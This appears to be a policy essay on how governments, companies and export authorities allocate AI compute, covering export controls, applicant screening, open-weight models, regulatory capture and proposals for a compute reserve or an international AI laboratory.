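The 2025 framework would also have left a loophole for smugglers. Because small orders did not count towards the cap, 30 separately owned front companies could have imported 51,000 H100s in a year without a licence, slightly more than the whole cap. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping about 200 or more H100s, so officials might have noticed the pattern in time. But if the front companies had ordered in smaller batches, BIS could have learned of the orders only from the buyers' certificates, which exporters could send up to 30 days after shipment.

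This kind of splitting is less useful for training models under the November rule. A Chinese company could still rent several hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres. But 750 H100s would take almost three years to complete GPT-4's training run, and chips in unconnected data centres can't easily work on one model. The chips could still run finished models or support many small experiments.

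### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

By November 2026 several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. That many chips could complete GPT-4's training run in about 78 days. The companies could also rent chips abroad, so the chip count understates the computing power available to them.

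Chinese developers have continued to produce models that foreigners want. Six of the seven models in Sarvam's Token Factory were Chinese, so the export controls did not shut these developers out of the market. The controls may still have had an effect. Republic World reports that Chinese companies face growing demand for compute, and nobody knows what they would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips.

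Opponents of the controls predicted that China would respond by making its own chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Beijing's behaviour partly supports this prediction. It restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use domestic chips, and about 600,000 of them ended up sitting in Hong Kong.

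Nvidia stopped shipping these chips to China in November 2026 without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The episode also counts against Huang's remedy, because by the time Washington allowed the sales, Beijing no longer wanted to depend on them. The earlier controls may have caused this shift, or China might have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. But once a country has decided to make its own chips, lifting the controls may not bring it back as a customer, and the United States loses some of its influence over how that country uses AI.

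### Compute for poorer countries

For most poor countries, money is a tighter limit than any export rule. At $5.60 per GPU-hour, renting 50,000 H100s for a year would cost about $2.5 billion. A government that can't afford this gains nothing from permission to import 50,000 chips or from an offer to double that number.

The main public programmes do little to share compute between countries. NAIRR, AIRR and India's scheme serve domestic users. The UK's Alignment Project accepts applicants from anywhere but selects them for safety research rather than need. US export promotion helps foreign customers who can pay.

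Buying computing time for researchers in poorer countries would cost much less than building national data centres there. At the same price per GPU-hour, a $10 million fund would buy about 1.8 million GPU-hours, enough for nearly 180 awards of 10,000 hours, the maximum for a British Gateway project. The fund would also have to pay some staff.

An allocator worried about misuse should prefer states that can prevent it, with competent investigators, working courts and secure data centres. These cost money, so the preference favours states that are already rich. All 18 of the framework's partners are high-income economies, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The middle group's caps also ignored population, giving India's 1.4 billion people the same number of chips as Luxembourg's roughly 700,000.

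One response is to help poorer states build the missing capacity. The framework offered them a larger cap as a reward but no money to help them earn it. Wealthier governments could pay to train customs officers and inspectors, or to set up a register of large chip purchases. Malaysia is moving in this direction. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such a register is cheap compared with a police force, because a country has only a few data centres large enough to matter. Outside inspectors could also use signal timing to check where chips are without relying on local officials.

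These measures are better at stopping chips from leaving the country than at stopping misuse inside it. A state needs much more expertise to investigate a cyberattack than to count GPUs. Helping poorer countries build capacity is worthwhile, but putting them on an equal footing will take years.

Remote access can start much sooner. The chips stay in a country that can protect them, and users elsewhere log in to accounts that the operator can close at once. The recipient country doesn't need a new power supply or guards for a server room. Even the November rule allows some remote access. A university in Kinshasa can't easily import an H100, because its country is on the embargo list, but a data centre abroad could rent the university up to several hundred H100s without triggering the new licence requirement.

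This convenience makes users dependent on a foreign government. Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to two models for 18 days in June 2026 because of a decision in Washington, regardless of how they had been using them. The new customer checks could also shut out harmless users. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. A data centre operator worried about its chip supply may find it easier to reject a small customer from a restricted country than to check the customer's documents.

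A research group is better off with compute that is occasionally interrupted than with none. A ministry or hospital that relies on AI every day needs more reliable access, and should have some chips in its own country. A few dozen are enough to run one copy of a large model, and if smugglers took them, they would do little to help anyone train a leading model. Poorer countries could therefore keep small installations for essential services and rent larger amounts of compute abroad for research and training. BIS could make this easier by restoring the exemption for small orders in countries where it now requires a licence.

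## How recipients are chosen and how often the choice is wrong

US export officials look mainly at a buyer's country and parent company, while NAIRR's reviewers mostly ask whether a project will work. Both can approve someone who goes on to misuse the compute or refuse someone who would have done no harm. How often each mistake happens depends on what the criteria measure and how rare misusers are.

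### What the criteria measure

The six cases use seven main kinds of criterion.

| Criterion | Where it matters most | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific merit | NAIRR, AIRR's research calls, the Alignment Project | Benefit |
| Commercial promise | Britain's Sovereign AI, India's call for model developers | Benefit, mainly economic |
| Type of institution | NAIRR, the Indian and Canadian subsidies | Neither directly, though an employer can deter misuse |
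| Stated purpose | EuroHPC, AIRR's priority fields, the cyber programmes | Both, if the applicant is honest |
| Safety practice | AIRR's ethics criterion, any subsidy for the safer developer | Risk of accidents and careless release |
| Security | Anthropic's second tier, the 2025 export framework | Risk of theft and diversion |
| Nationality or location | Export rules, eligibility for NAIRR and AIRR | Risk of diversion in export rules, otherwise neither |

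Allocators have better evidence about benefit than about risk. A reviewer can read a proposal, look up the team's earlier results and check its estimate of the hours it needs. Even this evidence may not be enough to rank strong proposals precisely. UKRI's decision to choose among them partly at random makes sense if reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but can't reliably tell the tenth best from the twentieth.

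Evidence about risk comes largely from the applicant. Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies can ask customers what they plan to do but often can't verify the answer. They propose checks like those banks use against money laundering. The warning signs include a place on a sanctions list, unclear sources of funding, directors with ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models usually need. Only the last concerns the project rather than the customer's connections, so a domestic company with clear accounts and a dangerous plan could pass.

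The type of institution is easier to check, but it is weak evidence of intentions. A researcher who meets India's requirement of five papers with five citations each has published work that others use, but may still be careless. The requirement also excludes harmless people who work outside universities.

### A vaccine laboratory and a horoscope app

Suppose two groups apply for the same 100,000 GPU-hours. One is a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens and wants to train a model to design vaccines. The other is a start-up that wants to generate personalised horoscopes.

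The vaccine laboratory's project could save many lives, but its model might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that the biological models that cause concern also speed up work on vaccines, diagnostics and disease surveillance, so suppressing them indiscriminately would weaken protection against disease. The paper adds that a model's usefulness depends on the user's expertise and access to laboratory equipment. The laboratory has both, which makes it better able to use the model well or to misuse it.

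A programme that chose only the applicants least likely to cause harm would prefer a horoscope app, which is nearly useless, to a laboratory that works with pathogens. If it considered only scientific merit, it would choose the laboratory without checking how the pathogens are stored or who will get the resulting model.

An allocator short of compute should compare each project's expected benefit, minus its expected harm, with what the next applicant could do with the same computing hours. The app's expected benefit and harm are both close to zero, so it ranks below almost any serious project. The laboratory's rank depends on whether the allocator can reduce the danger without losing much of the benefit, for example by requiring secure storage and limiting who can use the model. If most of the danger remains, the allocator should refuse even an excellent proposal.

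Heim and Anderljung wanted NAIRR to consider responsible practice alongside scientific merit. The two need separate decisions, because if a panel adds the scores together, high marks for science can make up for poor safety. The panel would do better to select recipients by benefit, then use risk to decide on what conditions, if any, they get compute.

### Screening 10,000 applicants

Misusers are probably rare among applicants, which makes even an accurate check hard to use. If 10 of 10,000 applicants would misuse their compute, a check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 9 misusers and about 500 other applicants.

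| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would misuse compute | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Would not | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

The check flags about 509 people, of whom 9 are true cases, and misses one. The probability that a flagged applicant would misuse compute is therefore:

9 / 509 ≈ 1.8%

If the allocator refuses everyone the check flags, it turns away about 55 harmless applicants for each misuser it stops. But the share of misusers falls from one in 1,000 among all applicants to about one in 9,500 among those who pass.

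A flag alone is therefore a poor reason to refuse an applicant, though it does justify a second check. If the second check had the same accuracy and made independent mistakes, it would flag about 8 of the 9 misusers and 25 of the 500 harmless applicants flagged by the first. Nearly one in four of those flagged twice would be a misuser. But two checks often rely on the same evidence, such as the applicant's nationality or employer, and then they make many of the same mistakes.

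These rates are assumptions, and the share of correct flags depends heavily on the number of misusers. With 100 misusers instead of 10, about 15% of flags would be correct, and with only one, about 0.2% would be.

### Checking only the largest requests

An allocator could instead check only applicants who ask for very large amounts. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 do so. If misusers are as rare among them as among everyone else, the group contains 0.1 misusers on average. The same check would flag about five harmless applicants and usually catch no misusers. Checking only this group would inconvenience fewer people, but each flag would be no more likely to be correct.

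A flag is more likely to be correct if misusers are more common among applicants making large requests. If two of the ten misusers are among these 100 applicants, the check flags about seven people, about two of them correctly. Reviewers can also be more careful, because the time needed to spend one hour on each of 10,000 applicants allows 100 hours on each of 100. If this care reduced false alarms from 5% to 1%, about two of every three flags would be correct.

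The other eight misusers would go unchecked. That is dangerous unless serious harm requires a lot of compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recommends thorough checks on a small number of very large customers because it focuses mainly on the development of the most advanced models. Egan and Heim agree and suggest starting checks at the amount of compute used to train models like GPT-4. They accept that their scheme would miss smaller models that could help with biochemical weapons or cyberattacks, and they would leave those models to other safeguards.

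### What banks have learned

Banks have checked their customers for decades, which gives some idea of what similar checks on cloud customers would involve. Egan and Heim report that for more than a decade after US reporting rules began in 1972, regulators didn't enforce them and banks largely failed to comply. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers also became more evasive. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some people split larger sums across accounts or days, which Congress later made a crime. Others hid behind shell companies.

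Compute buyers could hide a large project by dividing it among several accounts or providers. Providers could compare records to spot this, but Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict what rivals can share. Identity checks are also getting harder. *Governing Through the Cloud* mentions websites that claim to use AI to produce convincing images of fake identity documents, and predicts that the same methods could produce false business records.

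Complying with rules against financial crime cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Checking only the few largest compute buyers would cost far less, but checking every customer could become a similar burden. The bank figure measures spending on compliance rather than the accuracy of the checks. An allocator could measure accuracy by giving reviewers realistic fake applications that hide dangerous plans, and by having a second team reassess a random sample of refusals.

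### Why a refusal may change little

Even a correct refusal prevents harm only if the applicant can't get the compute elsewhere. A refused applicant could rent 10,000 GPU-hours, the maximum British Gateway award, for $56,000 at $5.60 per hour. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before providing advanced AI compute, and the November 2026 export rule mainly concerns customers linked to restricted countries.

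Refusals therefore have the greatest effect on applicants without money. A criminal group with $56,000 can rent the hours elsewhere, while a harmless university group without a budget has to abandon its project. When a public programme uses a check like the one above, wrongly refusing harmless applicants is fairly certain to hurt them, but correctly refusing dangerous ones may prevent little misuse.

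A shortage of compute could make refusals matter more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If prices rise, fewer refused applicants will be able to afford a substitute, though the increase will hardly affect those who need only a few chips.

Some applicants who are refused compute can download a model whose weights are public instead of training their own. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't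 seen.

In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If that comparison includes restricted models such as Mythos Preview, the first defenders' head start may be shorter than the 8 to 14 months implied by Anthropic's forecast. Epoch AI also reported that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack would cost roughly $1,000, which attackers could pay without a compute award.

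*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that even a leading model may need only a few GPUs to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run smaller models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, although small models may do better on tests than in real use. Safety training offers limited protection once the weights are public. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

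### Harm that needs little compute

Many harmful uses of AI need less compute than ordinary research. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated the compute behind several kinds of digital attack, including disinformation, fraud with cloned voices and targeted phishing. He worked out the text, images and audio that past campaigns would require, measured how much compute small AI models use to produce each, and varied the assumptions. Ten V100s, an older chip that NAIRR also offers, would provide more compute than even the upper estimate for any of the campaigns. Ten of these chips in a working system would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

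Puri then measured the compute used by five legitimate tasks: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation system. Each used more than any of the harmful campaigns, so a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also catch all five legitimate users. His estimates assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out the attacks, which he says nobody has fully proved. If they aren't yet, they may be soon, because in data on more than 5,000 open models, the size needed for a given test score fell about tenfold in a year.

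Specialised biological models are a harder problem because they could contribute to much greater harm. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. At the efficiency assumed in the GPT-4 estimate, that is at most 94,000 H100-hours, less than half the smallest award in Britain's AI for Science call. AlphaFold 2 is widely useful, but a model of similar size trained for another purpose might not be. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 operations. The threshold for other models was 10^26, a thousand times higher.

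An allocator could set a lower review threshold for biology, as Heim and Anderljung suggested. It would still have to find the relevant projects, which is difficult because an applicant can describe a dangerous model as general protein research. For biological weapons, checking who orders genetic material or uses a laboratory may stop more misuse than checking who uses compute, because someone has to physically make a harmful design before it can hurt anyone.

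### Falling compute needs

Any fixed threshold also weakens over time, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely:

| Source | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|
| Study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times |
| Estimates cited by Barnett | 3 to 60 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10 |
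| Epoch AI's best guess | About 10 times, probably between 2 and 50 |

The range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its direct method as quite unreliable because it had few models to compare. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes the later stages of training, which most other estimates leave out or only partly capture.

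The differences matter for tiered access. With the earlier example of a review threshold at 1% of GPT-4's training compute, a team could train a model as capable as GPT-4 without a review two years after GPT-4's training if compute needs fell tenfold a year, or after more than six and a half years if they halved each year. Sastry and colleagues, as well as Egan and Heim, recommend reviewing such thresholds regularly, but lowering them subjects more harmless projects to review, as Puri's comparison shows.

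Groups with little compute may gain less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. In one of its experiments, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. However, the paper extrapolates from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, so its conclusion is uncertain. Small users can also train on the output of large models, which lets them benefit from compute that someone else paid for.

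Compute still limits who can build the most capable models. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls over time, but the compute needed to stay at the frontier rises. An allocator can therefore influence who builds the newest models for longer than it can keep a particular dangerous ability scarce.

### Controls after the award

An allocator can release compute in stages, because it learns more about recipients once they start work. It could give a team with a million-hour award 100,000 hours first, then read a short report and compare the usage records with the plan before releasing more. If the team is wasting its hours, the allocator keeps the other 900,000. Staging does less to prevent misuse, since 100,000 hours is far more than Puri's campaigns would need.

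Usage records can often show that a team is serving customers instead of training, but not that it has trained a different model of the same size. Detecting that would require inspecting the team's code or data, and some cloud companies sell "confidential computing" that makes it technically impossible for the companies to inspect either.

Sastry and colleagues warn that the records kept for closer monitoring could expose trade secrets or private information, and that a central store of them would attract thieves. Academics would also have to trust officials or competitors with unpublished ideas. Good research often departs from its proposal because the first results were surprising, and monitoring could discourage scientists from pursuing such results. Most alerts will also be false, for the same reason that most flagged applicants are harmless. The allocator should ask for an explanation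 before it cuts anyone off, unless the danger is immediate.

Suspending an account stops further use of rented chips, but it doesn't recover a trained model. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that it may be impossible to prove that every copy is gone. If a model could be dangerous, the allocator should therefore decide before training starts where the weights will stay and who may use them. The review should also come before the last large block of hours.

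Security conditions can help prevent model weights from being stolen or leaked, but guards, audits and restricted networks cost more than small laboratories can afford. If the allocator requires these measures without paying for them, the awards will go to large institutions. It could instead host the few sensitive projects on its own secure machines. Biology may need more, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats it as an open question whether anyone can reliably verify biological designs and model capabilities.

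### Shifting the balance

Defenders of compute allocation can accept most of these limits and reply that allocation works if it shifts the balance towards protective work, even if it doesn't stop every misuser. Sastry and colleagues suggest subsidising inference for defensive tools, and perhaps requiring developers who build technologies with subsidised compute to open-source those that mainly help defenders.

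Selecting recipients is easier when the aim is to support more protective projects. Suppose 10,000 groups apply for compute and ten of them would misuse it. Reviewers could raise the number of awards for protective projects from 200 to 400 without identifying those ten. They would have to judge each project's benefit, which they do better than judging applicants' intentions. Some reviewers would still have to look for dangerous side effects, because a tool that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

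The reply is stronger in some fields than in others. A detector of cloned voices or a tool that patches software can protect many people once it exists. Biology may favour the attacker because, as Puri points out, designing a pathogen could be easier than producing a vaccine and getting it to a whole population. More compute for vaccine design would speed up the design, but not manufacturing or distribution. Organisations may also lack the staff to use the defences they receive, as the volunteer software maintainers did.

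Allocators would need several kinds of evidence to show that the balance had shifted. They could publish the share of GPU-hours that goes to protective work. India's safety programme gets about 0.2% of its mission's budget, which suggests that this share would start low, although not all of that money pays for compute. They could then compare applicants who narrowly won awards with those who narrowly missed them, to see whether the awards had produced new defences. Finally, they would have to check whether people were using those defences and whether the users' losses from attacks fell relative to those of comparable organisations without them.

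In cybersecurity, the most useful measure may be how long users take to install a published fix, compared with how long an attacker needs to exploit the flaw. Counting published fixes could be misleading because, as Epoch AI's October result shows, a published fix can help attackers until users install it. A programme that speeds up fixes but not their installation could therefore leave users less safe for a time.

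## Who benefits and who decides

An allocator can choose good projects and still treat applicants unfairly or let most of the benefit go to its chip suppliers. Outsiders can correct these problems only if they know how the allocator decides and have a way to object.

### Four kinds of allocator

| Allocator | Who appoints it | What outsiders can see | What a refused applicant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
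| Peer reviewers (NAIRR, AIRR's research calls) | The funding body, though applicants reviewed one another in AIRR's 2026 call | The criteria and, for NAIRR, each award | Apply again |
| Officials and ministers (India's committee, Britain's Sovereign AI) | The government | The criteria and, in India, monthly decisions | Apply again, or ask a court to review the procedure |
| Companies (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Their own management | Whatever they choose to publish | Apply to the same company again |
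| Export authorities (BIS) | The US president appoints the head, with the Senate's consent | The rules, but seldom individual licences | Appeal to the head of BIS |

Officials usually take expert advice and then decide who gets compute, so peer reviewers have less power than they seem to. NAIRR's matching committee can cut an award that reviewers support, and officials made the final decision in AIRR's 2026 call.

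Ministers have to answer questions in parliament, which is how the average price under India's scheme became public, but companies don't. An exporter's appeal goes to the official who runs BIS. Foreign buyers have even less influence. Brazilians at a university that can't get chips, for example, can't vote for the US president, who appoints that official.

A court hearing is the only route in the table that takes the case outside the organisation that made the decision. Judges normally consider whether officials followed the rules, not whether they chose the best project. A hearing can also take longer than the award would have lasted.

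### Three complaints about fairness

An applicant who is refused compute might complain that a similar applicant was approved, that the successful applicants already had plenty of compute, or that the allocator disliked what the research might find. Each complaint requires different evidence and a different remedy.

Unequal treatment of similar applicants is often a matter of chance. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a study of nine NSF programmes in which agreement between reviewers ranged from 0.18 to 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. At the Austrian Science Fund it was 0.38 to 0.55. Better-matched reviewers might not help much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors it examined, which included reviewers'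 experience and expertise, had only small effects on agreement.

Reviewer disagreement matters most among good proposals, because funders have to choose between them. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a weak application deserved funding 81–82% of the time, but only 33–35% of the time for top-scoring ones. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a similar problem at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. One analysis found that review scores could identify the best 2% of grants but were almost useless for ranking those between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. The agency's cut-off usually falls between the 10th and 20th. For two grants in the best fifth, the one with the better score would be the more successful about 54% of the time, compared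 with 50% by chance.

Reviewers don't always disagree this much. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement in an EU programme for researchers' training and careers, perhaps partly because the proposals were so good. But reviewers can agree because they share a prejudice. In *Homophily in grant evaluations*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026) examined 37,073 applications to the European Research Council and found that reviewers gave higher scores to applicants from their own country. Better knowledge of those applicants' work is unlikely to explain the difference.

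The complaint that awards go to those who already have ample resources is partly about prestige. The Beckman Foundation, an American charity, tested a remedy by telling applicants for a young investigators' award to omit their names and institutions from initial proposals. Hultgren, Patras and Hicks (2024), in *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications*, compared four years under this policy with the four years before it and found less bias towards prestigious institutions. The applicants may also have changed between the two periods, so the policy might not explain the whole difference.

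Compute programmes could copy this only in part, because NAIRR judges a team's experience and AIRR looks for evidence of past GPU use in its large calls. One group of reviewers could judge the science without seeing applicants' names while another checks their experience. Teams that own GPUs would still have an advantage, because they can do trial runs and submit a convincing estimate of the hours they need. A team without GPUs has to guess unless it first gets a small award such as AIRR's Gateway.

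Exclusion of unpopular or critical research is the hardest of the three to detect. Researchers who expect a refusal may never apply, and an allocator can usually give a respectable reason for refusing those who do. Officials can say priorities have changed, as they did when NAIRR stopped giving preference to safety projects. A company can tell a critic that access to its model would be too risky. Comparing success rates for critical and uncritical proposals with similar scores would reveal some of this bias, but only if the allocator kept the scores and let outsiders see them.

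### How regulatory capture happens

Companies can gain while the public loses out through regulatory capture or value capture. In regulatory capture, companies influence official decisions, as when a ministry drops a safety review because a chip company lobbied against it. Value capture occurs when private firms take most of the benefit of compute that the ministry pays for, which can happen even if the ministry holds a fair competition and every official acts honestly.

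In Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, regulatory capture requires both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that caused it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely, all of which apply to AI compute: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and concentrated resources.

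Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 and asked how companies influence American policy. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers pay attention to, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine.

These channels could work together in a compute programme. A chip company persuades ministers that the country's main problem is a shortage of chips. Officials then ask chip experts, many of whom work for the company, how many chips to buy and what kind. Academics who might object rely on the company for research credits. No step requires a bribe, and each looks like ordinary consultation.

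In the economist George Stigler's classic theory of regulatory capture, established firms seek strict rules to keep out competitors. In compute allocation, such rules could be security conditions that only the largest companies can afford to meet. Most of the interviewees were more worried about weak rules or none at all, and most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

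In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of corporate capture in 100 news articles about four policy events between 2023 and 2025. The most common patterns included arguments that regulation stifles innovation, along with breaches or contentious readings of existing laws. The paper also describes officials who own shares in companies they regulate, and retaliation against researchers. Because the articles cover moments when companies lobby hardest, the findings are better evidence of the forms capture takes than of how common it is.

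Public consultations seem to be a less important channel for company influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. Companies' comments contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming officials with technical material. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is reassuring about written comments, but companies can also hire former officials or meet current ones in private.

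Tran and colleagues also warn, as earlier research did, that a rule isn't proof of capture just because it benefits one group. Nvidia would welcome a large public order for GPUs whether or not it had lobbied for one. To show capture, an investigator would need evidence that lobbying changed the decision, such as a draft that officials rewrote after meeting with the company.

### How value capture happens

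*Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) lists value capture among the common challenges for public compute. Davies and Vipra work with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for a longer report, *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025).

Private companies can start to capture the value of public compute when a government buys the computer. If the government asks specifically for AI chips, few suppliers can bid and it loses bargaining power. Its staff then learn CUDA, the software needed to use Nvidia's GPUs, often from the suppliers. This makes the government more likely to buy from Nvidia again. A company may later train a model on the public computer and keep both the model and the profits.

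A subsidy for private providers can have the same result. Some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that governments can end up needlessly paying for deals between large domestic AI companies and large foreign chip suppliers. India's subsidy helped pay Sarvam's bill from a cloud provider, which had presumably spent much of its money on Nvidia's chips. Sarvam kept the model, and the government may get only a small stake in the company.

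The public can get a good bargain from publicly funded compute even when companies profit from it. A government has to pay someone for chips, and a start-up that gets rich from a new cancer test may still save many lives. How much the public benefits matters more than how much the company earns, but few programmes measure the public benefit. The estimated return of £6 for every £1 Britain spent on AI compute doesn't by itself show who received the £6.

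### Why governments still need industry

Excluding companies from public compute entirely would be a mistake. Davies and Vipra consider it close to impossible for all but a few countries to bring chip production home in the next few years. Governments also need advice on what to buy. ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer, uses only general-purpose processors, and some experts now regard it as the wrong choice because it is poorly suited to AI. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is unavoidable and useful, since companies know things about AI that regulators don't.

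Officials can use suppliers' technical knowledge without giving them control. A supplier can explain what its chips can do, while independent engineers check the claims and officials with no stake in the sale decide what to buy. NAIRR comes close to this arrangement when it selects projects, because reviewers judge the proposals before its suppliers get involved. But the suppliers sit on the matching committee. Their representatives could explain what the machines can handle without having a vote, at least on projects that criticise their employers.

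Governments could also hire more engineers of their own, as Wei and colleagues recommend. Hiring them costs money and takes years, because AI companies pay far better. Until then, officials will depend on companies' advice, but they can at least ask several competing suppliers the same question.

### A government compute reserve

Most public programmes control a tiny part of the world's compute, so a captured or careless allocator can do only limited damage. A government compute reserve would be far more powerful. Sastry and colleagues discuss one as a way to control the overall pace of AI but do not endorse it.

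One government, or several acting together, would create a reserve by buying most or all of the leading manufacturers' most advanced chips at market prices. The reserve would resell the chips or rent out time on them, more slowly if AI seemed to be getting too dangerous. It could also refuse large sales to buyers it had not vetted. The United States might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. Manufacturers would still sell all their chips at full price, so they would keep their incentive to build factories, which a cap on production would weaken.

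In the paper's illustration, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months and decides at its first review that AI is advancing somewhat too fast for society to adapt. Customers therefore receive only half of what they ordered in the previous six months. The reserve buys the other half and keeps it for at least another six months.

Suppose a company has 200,000 chips and orders 100,000 more every six months. How many chips the company ends up with depends on whether the reserve later releases the ones it held back.

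| Time | No reserve | Half of each order held for six months | Half of each order held indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 6 months | 300,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 12 months | 400,000 | 350,000 | 300,000 |
| 18 months | 500,000 | 450,000 | 350,000 |

With a six-month hold, the company stays 50,000 chips behind, which is three months' worth of orders. To cause a bigger delay, the reserve would have to hold more chips or hold them longer. Meanwhile, developers would keep the chips they already had, and their algorithms and data would continue to improve.

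The same rule is much harder on newcomers. After six months the company has 17% fewer chips than it otherwise would, but a start-up that began with none has 50% fewer. Exempting small orders would solve most of this problem, although large buyers might then split their orders among front companies.

Buyers could also evade the rule by ordering more chips than they want. A company that wanted 100,000 chips could order 200,000, receive half and have the reserve pay for the rest. The reserve could prevent this by basing each buyer's share on its past purchases, but that would help established companies even more.

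### Central banks, oil reserves and abuse of power

Sastry and colleagues point to central banks and oil reserves as signs that a compute reserve is feasible. Central banks show that an institution can manage an important resource while partly protected from party politics and private interests. But a central bank usually has a measurable target, such as 2% inflation, and nobody has a comparable measure of whether society is keeping up with AI. The reserve could publish safety tests for developers to pass before the next release of chips, as the paper suggests, but choosing those tests would be a political decision. A reserve would also have to buy its chips, whereas a central bank creates money at almost no cost.

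Oil reserves are a weaker comparison. The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve exists to relieve shortages, whereas a compute reserve would deliberately create one. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, restricts supply, but mainly so its members can earn more from their own oil. Oil also keeps its value in storage much better than chips do. If the compute used to train notable models doubles every six months, a block of chips just large enough to train one will be half the size needed after six months in reserve.

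Unlike oil, chips can be used while they are held in reserve. Six months on 50,000 H100s would be worth about $1.2 billion at $5.60 per GPU-hour, so leaving them idle would be very expensive. The reserve could rent them out for graphics or less risky AI projects, but it would have to make sure that customers weren't secretly training advanced models on them. Usage records alone might not reveal that.

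The greatest danger is abuse of power. A government could delay chips for a newspaper or university that criticised it and call the delay a safety measure. Companies would have a strong incentive to influence allocation decisions, and anyone who learned of a decision early could profit on the stock market. If several countries ran the reserve together, they could use it to hold back other countries.

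Sastry and colleagues note that societies rarely trust policymakers with the power to set the pace of a field. A reserve would be safer if the officials running it had to hold back the same share of every large order rather than choose among buyers, because they would have fewer chances to reward friends. Even so, such a reserve would make sense only if AI were advancing dangerously fast and the government were likely to use the delay well.

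### A CERN for AI

An international laboratory, which supporters often call a "CERN for AI", would use shared compute without taking control of everyone else's. Other common models are the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose members include the United States, China and Russia. These projects show that rivals can share equipment that is too expensive for most of them to build alone.

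Sastry and colleagues describe several versions of an international AI laboratory. The laboratory could offer compute to any large AI project, train the most advanced models itself, work on public goods such as medical research, or study how to understand and control AI. Member countries could use its models through an interface or, with very strong security, receive copies to run themselves. The laboratory might publish a model's weights once better models had made the older one less dangerous.

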